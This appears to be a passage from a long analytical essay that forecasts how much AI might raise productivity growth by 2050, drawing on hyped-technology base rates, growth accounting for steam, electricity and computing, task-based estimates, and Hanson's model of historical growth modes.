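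A crash might also leave less behind than earlier ones did, because AI chips become outdated within a few years, whereas railway track lasted for decades after its first owners went bankrupt. The Slashdot article compares talk about AI to the craze for NFTs, digital certificates of ownership that sold for enormous sums in 2021 and soon lost nearly all their value.

Nate then rejects the idea that AI is a bubble, partly because ChatGPT already had 700 million weekly users. By contrast, few people ever had a practical use for an NFT. Derek Thompson, the podcast's host, had been convinced AI would be one of the largest bubbles in the history of capitalism, but he began to change his mind when revenue at OpenAI and Anthropic grew rapidly. The 95% figure also describes only what companies got out of early trials, which is narrower than the headlines suggested. A trial can fail because the firm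 hasn't yet learned to use the technology. Gartner says concerns about generative AI have shifted from what the models can do to whether applications are reliable and pay for themselves.

The reply convincingly rebuts the comparison with NFTs, but it should reassure investors much less, since revenue can grow very fast and still be too small to justify a trillion dollars of construction. Even if Kedrosky is right about the bubble, AI could still raise productivity as much as the internet did. A forecaster who expects a small effect needs a different argument, such as Acemoglu's that firms will profitably automate only a small share of their work.

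### The share that became general-purpose

Nobody seems to have counted how many hyped technologies became general-purpose, but a forecaster can get a rough idea from well-known cases. The table lists ten hyped technologies. A technology counts as general-purpose if it is one of the eight on Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's list.

| Technology | Height of expectations | What followed | On the list of general-purpose technologies? |
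| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Railways | 1840s | Crash, then a lasting network | Yes |
| Electricity | 1880s | Crash in London, slow spread | Yes |
| Radio | 1920s | Crash, then mass use in broadcasting | No |
| Aviation | 1920s | Crash, then steady growth in air travel | No |
| Nuclear power | 1950s | High costs, a limited share of electricity | No |
| Computers | 1960s | Crash in electronics shares, then wide use | Yes |
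| Supersonic airliners | 1960s | Small fleet, later withdrawn | No |
| The internet | 1990s | Crash, then wide use | Yes |
| Virtual reality | 1990s | Long delay, mostly games and training | No, so far |
| Blockchain | 2010s | Repeated crashes, mostly speculation | No, so far |

Four of the ten qualify, or 40%. Even if these were a random sample of all hyped technologies, ten cases would give only a rough estimate, with a 90% confidence interval from about 15% to 70%. They aren't a random sample, because people remember successes and spectacular failures and forget the rest. If ten equally hyped failures are missing from the table, the share drops to 20%. A forecaster could also raise it to four of seven, or 57%, by removing supersonic airliners as too narrow and the last two technologies marked "so far" as undecided.

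Gartner's charts give a much lower figure. The 2024 chart alone has 25 technologies, and few of the 1995 entries are still on it, so Gartner has certainly listed more than 40 in total. The internet is the only one of Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's eight that was new when the charts began. Even if we also counted smartphones, cloud computing and machine learning as successes, four out of more than 40 would be under 10%. That rate is too low for the class as defined here, because Gartner's analysts include many technologies that nobody expected to transform the whole economy.

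A reasonable estimate from this reference class alone is therefore a 10 to 40% chance that AI becomes general-purpose. On that estimate, a small effect on productivity is more likely than not. The lower end is plausible because the charts include too many minor technologies, and the upper end is plausible because the remembered cases leave out too many failures.

A stricter rule for inclusion changes the estimate more than any dispute over individual cases. Suppose the class contains only technologies for which investors or governments paid for construction on a national scale before the returns were clear. Railways, electricity, nuclear power and the internet qualify, and three of the four became general-purpose. AI also qualifies, and a forecaster can apply the rule without knowing the outcome. But that 75% rests on only four cases, and one more failure would reduce it to 60%.

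## Counting general-purpose technologies

Even if AI becomes a general-purpose technology, it could raise productivity growth a little or a lot, and the effect could come in 2030 or 2060. Economic historians have measured a few earlier general-purpose technologies closely enough to give forecasters figures for the size and timing of their effects.

### Whether AI belongs in the class

The three criteria for a general-purpose technology are wide use, continuing improvement and further inventions. They follow Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's *General Purpose Technologies "Engines of Growth?"*. The third criterion means that the technology makes research more productive in the industries that use it.

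In *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025) applied these criteria to generative AI and found the clearest evidence for improvement. The cost of training a model of a given size halved about every eight months up to 2024, and the price of a unit of computing power on comparable Nvidia chips fell by 24% a year between 2007 and 2024. They also found many follow-on inventions, such as programming assistants and software that connects AI models to robots. Adoption was the hardest criterion to support. In the surveys they cite, it ranges from about 9% of American firms, in a Census Bureau sample with few large companies, to 72% in a McKinsey survey with many. They still call the case that generative AI is general-purpose "compelling".

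Most technologies meet all three criteria to some degree, and nobody has set a threshold. Nearly all workers need lighting, and demand for light bulbs led to central power stations. Yet Baily and colleagues use the light bulb as their example of an invention that is not general-purpose.

The best-known list comes from the economists Richard Lipsey, Kenneth Carlaw and Clifford Bekar, who named 24 general-purpose technologies in a 2005 book. Baily and colleagues reproduce 16 of them: the domestication of plants, writing, iron, the waterwheel, the three-masted sailing ship, printing, the factory system, the steam engine, the railway, the internal combustion engine, electricity, the motor vehicle, mass production, lean production, the computer and the internet. The other eight are the domestication of animals, the smelting of ore, the wheel, bronze, the iron steamship, the aeroplane, biotechnology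 and nanotechnology.

These entries are very different kinds of thing. Mass production and lean production are ways of organising work, not devices. The steam engine, the railway and the iron steamship count as three technologies, although steam drove all of them. Lipsey and his co-authors included nanotechnology because of what they expected it to do this century.

The choice of list also changes the base rates. Aviation counted as a failure in the earlier table of ten hyped technologies because Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone leave it off their list. The longer list includes it, so the share of those ten that count as general-purpose rises from 40% to 50%.

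General-purpose technologies are easier to identify in hindsight than at the time. In 1800, three decades after Watt patented his engine, steam engines supplied 35,000 horsepower in Britain, compared with 120,000 from water power. Someone applying the three criteria that year could reasonably have decided that steam was a specialised technology for pumping mines and driving some mills.

### Measuring what a technology added

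Growth accounting splits the growth of output per worker into the part that comes from giving each worker more capital and a remainder, which is the growth of total factor productivity:

growth of output per worker = *s* × growth of capital per worker + growth of total factor productivity

Here *s* is capital's share of national income, usually about a third. Economists use this share as the weight because, in competitive markets, owners of capital earn what their capital adds to output.

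To isolate one technology, historians do the same sum for its own capital and its own industry:

contribution = (income share of the technology's capital × growth of that capital per worker) + (the industry's output as a share of GDP × growth of the industry's total factor productivity)

Crafts (2004), in *Steam as a General Purpose Technology*, estimated that steam railways added 0.26 percentage points a year to the growth of British output per worker between 1850 and 1870. Railway capital earned 2.1% of GDP and grew by 5.9% a year per worker, which contributed 0.12 points. The railways' output was 4.0% of GDP and their total factor productivity grew by 3.5% a year, which contributed the other 0.14.

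The same arithmetic shows why a new technology adds so little at first, however fast it spreads. Between 1760 and 1800, steam power per worker grew by 4.3% a year. But income from steam engines was only 0.1% of GDP, so the extra capital added 0.004 percentage points to annual growth.

The table combines the estimates for steam with estimates for electricity and for information and communications technology (here called "computing") from Crafts and Woltjer's *Growth accounting in economic history* (2021).

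| Technology | Period | Points added per year to growth of labour productivity | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Steam, Britain | 1760–1800 | 0.01 | Crafts |
| | 1800–1830 | 0.02 | |
| | 1830–1850 | 0.20 | |
| | 1850–1870 | 0.41 | |
| | 1870–1910 | 0.31 | |
| Electricity, United States | 1899–1919 | 0.10 | Crafts and Woltjer |
| | 1919–1929 | 0.14, or 0.37 with spillovers | |
| | 1929–1941 | 0.20 | |
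| Computing, United States | 1974–1995 | 0.77 | Crafts and Woltjer |
| | 1995–2004 | 1.50 | |
| | 2004–2012 | 0.64 | |

All three had a moderate effect in their best years, though electricity's was moderate only if the estimate includes spillovers, meaning gains in the industries that used it. Railways supplied 0.26 of steam's 0.41 points a year between 1850 and 1870, but Lipsey's list counts railways separately. Without them, steam had a small effect, adding at most 0.24 points a year in any of these periods.

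None of the three came near 3 points. Historians haven't made comparable estimates for most of the other technologies on the list, but total productivity growth limits how much each could have added. American output per hour grew fastest between 1948 and 1973, at about 3.3% a year. To add more than 3 points, a single technology would have had to supply nearly all of that growth.

We can therefore be fairly confident that none of the ten technologies since 1750 among the 16 above had a large effect in the leading economy of its day. Laplace's rule, applied to no successes in ten cases, gives a chance of 1 in 12, or about 8%, that the next one will. Applied to only the three measured technologies, it gives 1 in 5. The true chance for this class is probably between the two, because the ten overlap too much to count as separate trials. Both figures apply to AI only if it is a typical member of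 the class.

### What the estimates leave out

Growth accounting measures how much of past growth came through a technology but, as Crafts points out, not how much slower growth would have been without that technology. The economic historian Robert Fogel argued that investors who couldn't build railways would have earned the normal return on something else. On his view, only the productivity term should count, which would reduce steam's best figure from 0.41 to 0.21 points and computing's from 1.50 to 0.72. This objection applies to AI forecasts because the question is how much AI will add compared with a world without it.

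Spillovers, by contrast, cause the basic method to understate a technology's contribution. If electric motors let a furniture maker rearrange its workshop, the method attributes the resulting productivity gain to furniture making instead of electricity. The economic historian Paul David estimated this effect by comparing American manufacturing industries in the 1920s, and found that productivity accelerated more where the use of electric motors grew faster. Including his result raises electricity's contribution in that decade from 0.14 to 0.37 points. There is no agreed method for measuring spillovers, and the estimates for steam and computing omit them.

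The remainder in the accounts is also a poor measure of technology. It includes economies of scale, the movement of workers into more productive industries, and errors in the price statistics (Crafts 2003, *Quantifying the Contribution of Technological Change to Economic Growth in Different Eras*). In 1996, the Boskin Commission in the United States thought that ignoring improvements in products might hide about 0.6 percentage points of growth a year. That is twice the boundary between a small and a moderate effect, so errors in price statistics alone could lead an economist in 2050 to misclassify AI's effect.

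Statisticians adjust computer prices for quality, and nobody has done quite the same for steam engines. This exaggerates computing's lead, but Crafts estimates the effect at slightly under 0.2 points, far less than the lead itself.

### Why the gains came late

Crafts estimates that steam had its greatest effect about 80 to 100 years after Watt's patent of 1769, or roughly from 1850 to 1870. Watt's engine burned 12.5 pounds of coal per horsepower each hour. High-pressure engines cut this to 5 pounds by the mid-nineteenth century and 2 pounds by the early twentieth. Before these improvements, water was often cheaper, and steam did not supply as much power as water until 1830.

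Electricity gave its main boost to American growth about 40 years after the first commercial power stations opened. Engineers had understood the technology long before then, and much of the delay came from the layout of factories.

In a mill driven by water or steam, a central rotating shaft powered the machines. Similar machines had to stand side by side along the shaft, regardless of the order of production. Replacing only the waterwheel or steam engine with an electric motor brought a limited gain. Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, date the larger gains to the 1910s, when wiring and smaller motors let each machine have its own power. Managers could then arrange machines in the order of production, which led to the assembly line. Crafts and Woltjer add that factories could now have a single storey and a lighter structure, and that materials were easier to move around. Owners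 whose old buildings were still sound therefore had little reason to switch quickly.

Computing made a difference much faster than steam. The microchip appeared in 1959, and between 1974 and 1995 computing was already adding 0.77 points a year, nearly twice steam's best. The economist Robert Solow joked in 1987 that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Crafts, in *The Solow Productivity Paradox in Historical Perspective*, finds that the contribution was already relatively large at that time, but people had expected too much too soon.

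Falling prices probably explain part of the difference in speed. A horsepower of steam in a Lancashire textile mill cost £20.40 a year in 1830 and £8 in 1870, a fall of a little over 2% a year. Computer prices fell by about 20% a year, and the price of the chips that run AI has fallen at a similar rate. This is a reason to expect a shorter lag for AI than for steam. But organisations will still need to reorganise, and that may be as slow for a hospital or law firm as it was for factory owners.

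The length of the lag matters less than the date from which a forecaster counts it, and the history of electricity does not show which event in AI corresponds to the first power station. Aghion and Bunel put electricity's lag at about thirty years and count from the 1990s, when researchers turned from hand-written rules to systems that learn from data, so the gains should arrive in the next few years. Counting thirty years from 2017, when researchers published the transformer design behind today's language models, gives 2047. Counting from the release of ChatGPT in 2022 gives 2052, which is too late to affect a forecast that stops in 2050.

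### Applying the past directly to AI

Aghion and Bunel also use history to forecast how much AI will raise productivity growth. In Europe, labour productivity growth rose with the electricity wave, from 1.8% a year between 1899 and 1913 to 3.1% between 1921 and 1932. If AI repeats that wave, they conclude, it will add 1.3 percentage points to annual growth over the next decade. In the United States, growth rose from 1.4% a year between 1984 and 1995 to 2.2% between 1996 and 2007, so a repeat of the digital wave would add 0.8 points. Both effects would be moderate. The earlier increases did not last, as growth fell back to 1.4% in Europe in the mid-1930s and to 1% in the United States after 2007.

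This method attributes the entire acceleration to the technology. This is implausible for Europe in the 1920s, when countries were also recovering from World War I. Aghion and Bunel leave out the years from 1914 to 1920 for this reason, but the recovery probably continued after that. Growth accounting for the United States, which suffered far less war damage, attributes at most 0.37 points to electricity in the same decade.

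The digital figure is more accurate. Computing's measured contribution rose from 0.77 points a year before 1995 to 1.50 after, an increase of 0.73, which is close to the 0.8 that Aghion and Bunel use. But computing's total contribution was larger than this increase, because it was already contributing before the boom. If AI eventually contributes as much as computing did, it will add about 1.5 points a year compared with a world without AI. The growth rate could rise by less than that if the contribution of older technologies fades at the same time.

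### Counting tasks instead

Acemoglu's forecast of 0.07 points a year comes from counting the tasks AI can help with. Aghion and Bunel repeat his calculation with their own reading of the evidence, and get anything from 0.07 to 1.24 points. The formula multiplies four numbers:

gain in total factor productivity over ten years = share of tasks exposed to AI (by value) × share of those tasks where AI is profitable × saving in labour costs × labour's share of the cost of those tasks

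| Input | Lowest | Preferred | Highest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tasks exposed to AI | 18.5% | 60% | 68% |
| Exposed tasks where AI pays | 23% | 50% | 80% |
| Saving in labour costs | 27% | 40% | 40% |
| Labour's share | 57% | 57% | 57% |
| Gain over ten years | 0.65% | 6.8% | 12.4% |
| Gain per year, in points | 0.07 | 0.68 | 1.24 |

Aghion and Bunel's "median estimate" of 0.68 is the product of their preferred inputs, not the median of a distribution of forecasts.

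Exposure varies by a factor of 3.7, profitability by 3.5 and the cost saving by 1.5. Multiplying them makes the highest result 19 times the lowest, so someone who is moderately pessimistic about each input ends up extremely pessimistic about the result. The formula gives Acemoglu's total of about 0.7% over ten years when the inputs are near the bottom of their ranges.

The two inputs that matter most, exposure and profitability, are also the least certain. Estimates of exposure near 20% come from studies of whether AI could save workers time on individual tasks. The estimates of 60% for the United States and 68% for Britain come from a study of the abilities each job requires. The 23% figure for profitability comes from a study of computer vision (software that interprets images) and reflects costs at the time. That share rises to about 50% within ten years if costs fall by 22% a year, and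 to about 80% if they halve every year. Using 23% for a whole decade therefore assumes that AI will not get cheaper, which is hard to defend after recent price falls.

By contrast, the estimates of cost savings come from experiments with real workers, and the disagreement about them is minor. Acemoglu averages a 14% gain among customer service staff and a 40% gain in writing tasks to get 27%. Aghion and Bunel use a later, higher figure for customer service and add an experiment in which programmers gained 56%, bringing the average to 40%.

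These forecasts are for total factor productivity, so we multiply them by about 1.5, as described earlier, to convert them to output per hour. The range is then 0.1 to 1.9 points, with the preferred estimate at about 1. Acemoglu's forecast is still small, the preferred estimate is moderate, and even the most optimistic inputs don't produce a large effect. The preferred estimate is also within the range of the historical comparisons, which is some reassurance, although Aghion and Bunel chose the preferred inputs themselves and already had the historical figures.

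The formula covers only the production of existing goods and services. It leaves out any effect of AI on the discovery of new ones, which Aghion and Bunel think could permanently raise growth by an amount they can't estimate. They also leave out a possible drag on growth, since the few large firms that control the data and computing power might keep new competitors out.

### Light bulbs, dynamos and microscopes

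Baily and colleagues distinguish technologies by how long they keep raising growth. The light bulb made workplaces safer and better lit, so productivity rose as firms installed it. Once every firm had done so, productivity stayed higher, but light bulbs no longer added to its growth.

The speed of adoption determines how much such a gain adds to annual growth in a forecast. Suppose a technology raises output per hour by 10% once everyone has it. It adds about 1 percentage point a year to growth in output per hour if adoption takes ten years, but only about 0.3 if adoption takes thirty, which moves it from the middle of the moderate range to the lower edge.

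The dynamo, which generates electricity from motion, raised growth for longer than the light bulb did because it kept prompting further inventions, including the redesigned factory. Each of these inventions had a shorter effect, like the light bulb's, but together they kept growth higher for decades. General-purpose technologies are those that, like the dynamo, keep prompting further inventions.

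The compound microscope made research more productive. A tool like this can raise growth for as long as research continues, because it speeds up later inventions. Baily and colleagues argue that generative AI is both a dynamo and a microscope, though their evidence that it is a microscope is weaker. Scientists account for 6.4% of requests to Anthropic's Claude and only 0.9% of American employment, which shows that they use AI but not that they discover more with it. Early drafts of the paper cited a study that reported large gains in materials science, but that study lost credibility after its author's university questioned it.

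Some earlier technologies were both general-purpose and helpful to researchers, as AI would be. Printing, the computer and the internet are among the general-purpose technologies above, and Baily and colleagues list the printing press, mainframe and personal computers, and the internet's basic protocol as inventions that improved research. Computing's effect peaked at 1.5 points a year, so on the record so far, helping researchers is not enough to produce a large effect.

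AI may also take too long to matter by 2050. Crafts (2021) argues in *Artificial intelligence as a general-purpose technology* that the essence of Britain's slow industrial revolution was a new method of invention, which sped up technological progress only in the long run. He thinks AI could be the basis of another such revolution.

### AI as a normal technology

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor make the fullest case for treating AI as an ordinary general-purpose technology, comparable with electricity and the internet. They distinguish between inventing AI methods, developing useful products and adopting them. Methods can advance within months, but adoption depends on how quickly people, organisations and laws change. Where mistakes are dangerous, as in medicine, firms and regulators have good reason to move slowly. They also warn that a system can score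 well on a test but be of limited use in the job the test is supposed to represent. They expect people to keep control of AI and to spend more of their working time supervising it.

The history of electricity supports the argument that adoption is slow. Factory owners could not get most of the benefit from better motors alone, because they also had to redesign their buildings. A forecaster who accepts this argument should expect AI to have a moderate effect spread over decades, with some chance that the decade of greatest impact comes after 2050.

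The main reply is that no earlier member of the class could do research on its own or replace human labour in general. A microscope needs a biologist to operate it, and electric motors made factory workers more productive without removing the need for them. This difference matters in growth accounting. If capital's share of income is a third, doubling capital while the number of workers stays the same raises output by 26%. If machines can also do the workers' jobs, investment can double both capital and labour, which doubles output.

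Baily and colleagues answer that a machine that can do any job will raise productivity only where it is cheaper than a person. Turning lead into gold is also technically feasible, but the cost is prohibitive. They also note that AI can qualify as general-purpose without human-level ability at every task.

The result of the task formula depends heavily on how this dispute is resolved. The savings of 27 to 40% come from experiments in which AI assisted people who stayed in their jobs. If AI replaced those people at negligible cost, the saving would be 100%. With the highest values for exposure and profitability, total factor productivity would then grow by an extra 3.1 points a year instead of 1.24. This figure is rough because the formula is an approximation that works best for small changes. Even so, the effect would be far larger than that of any general-purpose technology measured so far.

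## Counting changes in the growth rate of the world economy

No general-purpose technology that historians have measured added more than about 1.5 percentage points to annual productivity growth. The precedents for a much larger effect are the few times the growth rate of the whole world economy changed. Robin Hanson made the best-known attempt to count these changes and extrapolate from them.

### Hanson's growth modes

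*Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998, revised May 2000) fits a model to two million years of world output. According to *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, by Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), earlier researchers had looked at population over such long periods, but Hanson was the first to use output.

Most of Hanson's figures come from the economic historian Brad De Long. For the last century or two, economists have estimates of world output. For earlier times, De Long started from estimates of population. Nearly everyone then lived close to subsistence, so output per head varied little, and he inferred it from how fast the population was growing. Hanson distrusted the three oldest figures, which came from speculation in a single 1960 article. He replaced them with two newer estimates of about 10,000 people in 2 million BC and about half a million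 around 750,000 BC. The finished series has 54 points.

A growth mode with a constant growth rate has a constant doubling time. The simplest way to model history with such modes is to add them up, as if each were a separate sector of the economy. A fast-growing sector makes no visible difference to the total while it is tiny. Eventually it outgrows the slower one, and the growth rate of the total jumps.

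Using a sum of exponentials, Hanson needed four terms to fit the data well. Their doubling times are 230,000 years for hunting, 860 for farming, 58 for a mode he could not name, and 15 for industry. The 58-year mode is probably a by-product of the method. Adding exponentials makes every transition fairly abrupt, and the industrial revolution wasn't abrupt, so the fit includes an extra mode between farming and industry.

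He therefore tried a more flexible way to combine an old mode *x* with a new mode *y*:

output = (*x*^*a* + *y*^*a*)^(1/*a*)

Economists call this a constant elasticity of substitution, or CES, form. When *a* is 1 it is the simple sum. A higher *a* makes the switch sharper, and an *a* close to zero makes it very gradual. At any moment, the growth rate of output is a weighted average of the two modes' growth rates, and the weight on the new mode is

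*y*^*a* / (*x*^*a* + *y*^*a*).

The fit gives an *a* of 2.4 for the change from hunting to farming and 0.094 for the change from farming to industry. Hanson finds the difference plausible because hunters and farmers competed for the same land and labour, whereas better farming freed workers for industry and industry gave farmers better tools.

This version needs only three modes, has as many free parameters as the four-term sum, and fits slightly better. Hanson prefers it.

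| Mode | Doubling time | Became dominant | Speed compared with the previous mode | Doublings of output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Animal brain size | 34 million years | 550 million BC | | about 16 |
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | about 150 times | 8.9 |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | about 250 times | 7.6 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | AD 2020 | about 140 times | at least 9.2 by 2000 |

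The top row describes the largest animal brains rather than an economy. Hanson includes it because an economy of human-like creatures could not start until brains were big enough.

In the CES fit, the industrial transition is so gradual that the world was still in the middle of it when Hanson wrote. This is why the industrial row has a date of 2020, later than most people would put the start of the industrial era, and a doubling time of 6.3 years, although world output was then doubling about every 15 years. The older, slower mode was still holding growth down, and the doubling time would fall towards 6.3 years as that mode's influence faded.

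In a later summary, quoted in Econlib (2004), Hanson also suggests that modes might follow one another because each becomes possible only when the previous one reaches a certain scale. Farming may have needed a dense enough population of hunters, and industry may have needed enough farmers. The new activity then grows quickly inside the old economy long before it affects the total. He suggests science as an example. The number of scientific journals has doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when world output took about a century to double.

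### Extrapolating to the next mode

To forecast the next mode, Hanson assumes that it will outpace industry by about the same factor as earlier modes outpaced their predecessors. Industry's doubling time is 6.3 years, or 329 weeks. Apart from rounding, dividing that by the ratios in the table gives his three sample values for the next doubling time, which are 1.3, 2.1 and 2.3 weeks. Even at 2.3 weeks, output would grow nearly seven-million-fold in a year.

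The three values agree closely, but the agreement depends on the choice of model. The four-term sum starts from a doubling time of 15 years and includes two smaller jumps, into and out of the unnamed 58-year mode. Its sample values for the next doubling time are 0.05, 0.1, 1 and 4 years. An earlier mailing-list message, *Long-Run Growth Trends* (Hanson, 1998), gave a similarly wide range of one month to four years. A doubling every four years would be extraordinary but imaginable.

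Hanson revised the paper again in December 2000. The May abstract has a doubling time in weeks, while the December abstract has the record "weakly suggest[ing]" one in days. In the May conclusion, the world economy "will likely see" a dramatic change within a century. In the December conclusion, quoted in Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth*, it "could see" one, with a doubling time of roughly two weeks or less. So he shortened the doubling time but became more cautious about whether the change would happen at all. In the 2004 summary, the range is 7 to 16 days, and the new growth mode should arrive within about 70 years.

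### Testing the model

Hanson checked his models by fitting them only to data up to 1900 and using them to predict how much output would grow over the next century. The four-term sum gave a factor of 35, and the CES model gave a factor of 22. The actual factor was 37.

The CES model did worse because, without the twentieth-century data, it put the middle of the industrial transition in 2060 instead of 2020. Its estimate of industry's doubling time hardly changed, at 6.4 years. Hanson concludes that his estimates of timing are less reliable than his estimates of growth rates. This is a problem for a forecast up to 2050, which depends on timing. The test was also easier than a real forecast, because he chose the form of both models after seeing the twentieth century.

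The years since 2000 are a fairer test. With Hanson's parameters, world output should have grown about 2.7-fold between 2000 and 2019 in the CES model and about 2.4-fold in the four-term sum. It only doubled, according to *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman 2020). Growth showed no sign of drifting towards a six-year doubling time.

This weakens the case for starting the extrapolation from a doubling time of 6.3 years. But starting from the 15 years that Hanson observed doesn't make the forecast much less extreme. If the next mode is 150 times faster, output would double about every five weeks.

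### Few cases and poor data

Hanson's extrapolation rests on only three transitions, two between economies and one from the evolution of brains. A commenter on the online essay *Phase transitions and AGI* wrote that, even if Hanson's model is right, we have "extremely sparse information" about the time between transitions. Karnofsky, on Cold Takes, sees no very strong reason why growth modes should follow any pattern in their timing or speed, though he still thinks Hanson's extrapolation is a reasonable best guess. The shortage of data is a separate problem from Yudkowsky's objection that AI differs too much from farming and industry for their record to be a guide.

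A small number of cases is a reason for wide uncertainty, and this also applies to the forecast that growth will stay steady. In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, Davidson (2021) notes that output per head in the leading economies has grown at a constant rate for 150 years. All of those years belong to one growth mode, so they are evidence of how steady growth is within the industrial era but very little evidence of how long the era will last.

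The ancient data are also poor. Only two of the 54 points are older than 10,000 BC, although the hunting era covers nearly all of the two million years. Those two points imply that the population doubled about every 220,000 years, so the fitted rate for hunting is little more than the slope between them.

Errors of this kind change the forecast of speed surprisingly little. If the true doubling time for hunters was half or twice Hanson's figure, the sample value of 1.3 weeks would become 2.7 or 0.7 weeks, and the other value from the economic record, 2.3 weeks, would not change. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* mentions Hanson's complaints about the older population figures and finds that its own conclusions don't seem sensitive to them either.

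Poor data are a bigger problem for the claim that growth was steady within each mode and changed only between modes. The main alternative interpretation is that growth has accelerated continuously as the economy got larger. Roodman fits a model of this kind in which output becomes infinite in a median year of 2047, though he does not take this result literally. Garfinkel's *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* uses a wider variety of datasets and methods than Roodman did, examines how well growth rates in the distant past can be estimated, and finds very little empirical support for continuous acceleration.

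Garfinkel's review weakens Hanson's case as well as his main rival's. If the data are too poor to show continuous acceleration, they are also too poor to show that the hunting and farming economies each grew at a constant rate for thousands of years. Garfinkel considers Hanson's series of exponentials the neatest alternative to continuous acceleration, but thinks growth within each early era more likely followed no simple pattern and only stayed below some rough ceiling.

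Hanson could give up the steady rates and keep a weaker claim. As Karnofsky points out, nobody seems to dispute that the modern era is far shorter than the earlier ones and has far faster growth. That is enough reason for a forecaster to take another acceleration seriously. Without steady rates, however, there is no good basis for predicting doubling times as precise as 1.3 or 2.3 weeks, or for calculating dates from the length of past modes.

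### The chance of a transition by 2050

Two transitions in about 10,000 years is one per 5,000 years. There are 24 years from the start of 2027 to the end of 2050, so the chance of a transition in that period is about 0.5%.

This calculation gives a year in the Stone Age the same chance of starting a transition as a year today. That is hard to believe if transitions come from new technology, since far more people now work on it. The world economy now grows by about the same percentage in one year as it did in 50 years of the farming era. A forecaster can allow for this by giving more weight to years in which more happens, for example by weighting each year by its economic growth.

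One such clock runs on technological progress. Davidson, in *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, asks when AI will be able to do virtually any cognitive task as well and as cheaply as a person. Among his comparisons is the class of technological developments that transformed work and society. Weighting each year by the technological progress made in it moves most of the chance into recent times, and gives an upper bound of about 1 in 130 a year. The chance of at least one such development in 24 years is then

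1 − (129/130)^24 ≈ 17%.

Davidson warns that choosing reference classes and relating them to AI takes highly subjective judgement. Hanson's table provides a rough check on Davidson's bound. It has two transitions in about 26 doublings of output since 2 million BC. At the pace of 2000 to 2019, output would double about 1.3 times in 24 years. If every doubling is equally likely to bring a transition, the chance of one by 2050 is about 10%, reasonably close to that bound.

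Hanson also measures time in doublings of output, but he doesn't assume that a transition is equally likely in each doubling. He assumes that the industrial mode will last for about as many doublings as one of the earlier modes did, so each earlier mode gives a sample date for the next transition. In the four-term sum, the dates are 1963, 2032, 2066 and 2162. The first has passed without a transition. One of the remaining three falls between 2027 and 2050, so if they are equally likely, the chance of a transition in that period is one in three. Output has grown more slowly than Hanson assumed, so the 2032 date should be about 2040, which is still within the period.

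His preferred CES model gives 1976, 1996 and 2072. Two of those dates had already passed when he wrote, and the third is too late. When he counted only the doublings of the industrial mode, he got 2067, 2075 and 2120, which are also outside the period.

| How the forecaster measures time | Chance of a transition, 2027 to 2050 |
| --- | --- |
| Calendar years | 0.5% |
| Technological progress, using Davidson's upper bound | 17% |
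| Doublings of output, Hanson's four-term sum | one sample date in three |
| Doublings of output, Hanson's preferred model | no sample dates |

The last row doesn't justify a forecast of zero. Adding one century of data moved the CES model's date for the industrial transition by 40 years, and a 20-year error would bring 2067 inside the period. The forecast of one in three is no more reliable, because it depends on a single date. A forecaster who leaves out the date based on animal brains would get one in two.

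The calendar clock seems the least defensible of the three, because it ignores everything that has changed since farming began. That leaves a chance of roughly 10 to 20%, which could be much too high or much too low. The forecast is also hard to prove wrong. A reader commenting on Hanson's blog, Overcoming Bias, complained that "within a century or so" is not much of a prediction, because hardly anyone who heard it will be alive to check.

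All these figures are chances of a transition from any cause, not only AI. Hanson mentions mature nanotechnology and computers that replace most human labour as possible causes. Roodman considers AI the most plausible cause of a great increase in output. If a forecaster thinks there is a 75% chance that AI would be the cause of a transition in this period, Davidson's bound of 17% becomes about 13% for a transition caused by AI.

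### Whether a transition would bring a large effect

Even an AI-driven transition would not necessarily add more than 3 percentage points to annual productivity growth by 2050. It would do so only if the new growth mode were faster in proportion to present growth and the transition were correspondingly quick, both of which Hanson's extrapolation assumes.

The first part of the assumption matters because past transitions look much smaller in percentage points. Farming raised the growth of world output from almost nothing to about 0.08% a year. Most of that growth went into supporting a larger population rather than raising incomes, so measured by productivity, farming's effect was close to zero. The industrial transition had a far larger effect. Roodman estimates that American output per person has grown 1.7% a year since 1820, compared with very little in the farming era. A third transition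 that added as many percentage points as the industrial one would therefore have a moderate effect.

| The next transition | Growth afterwards | Effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Adds as many points as the industrial transition did | productivity grows by a little under 4% a year | moderate |
| Multiplies growth by 2.5, as in England | productivity grows by about 5% a year | on the boundary between moderate and large |
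| Multiplies growth by 10 | output doubles every 18 months or so | large |
| Multiplies growth by 140 or more | output doubles within weeks | large |

The tenfold increase comes from another of Hanson's papers, which the comment on Overcoming Bias quotes. That paper uses an economic model of machine intelligence instead of the historical record. In this model, world output grows by 4.3% a year without machine intelligence. With it, the instantaneous growth rate is 45%, so output doubles every 18 months. This is much slower than a doubling every two weeks, so someone can expect the growth rate to multiply without accepting the ratios in Hanson's historical table.

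There is some reason to think of changes in the growth rate as multiples. If a new mode of growth begins in a small sector that keeps its own growth rate as it takes over, the economy's later growth depends on how fast that sector was already growing. Hanson observes that computer hardware had doubled every one to two years for decades. An economy growing at that pace would grow by 40 to 100% a year. But he also observes that fast-growing activities almost always slow down once the size of the rest of the economy limits them, so hardware could easily slow down too.

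The speed of the change is the weaker part of the assumption, because a change as slow as England's industrial revolution would barely show in the statistics by 2050. Hanson's CES model avoids this problem because the time a new mode takes to become dominant depends on *a* and on the gap between the two growth rates, so a faster-growing mode takes over sooner. With his parameters, the industrial mode takes about 430 years for its weight to rise from 10% to 90%. A mode with a doubling time of 2.3 weeks and the same *a* takes three years.

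In Hanson's example of such a transition, the change becomes noticeable in 2041, and by 2047 output would have grown by a larger factor than it did from 2 million BC to 2040. Nothing in the record of the industrial revolution shows that a transition can happen in six years. The result comes from applying the formula to a growth rate that no economy has ever had. Laws, buildings and habits also have to change, and there is no obvious reason they should change 140 times faster than before.

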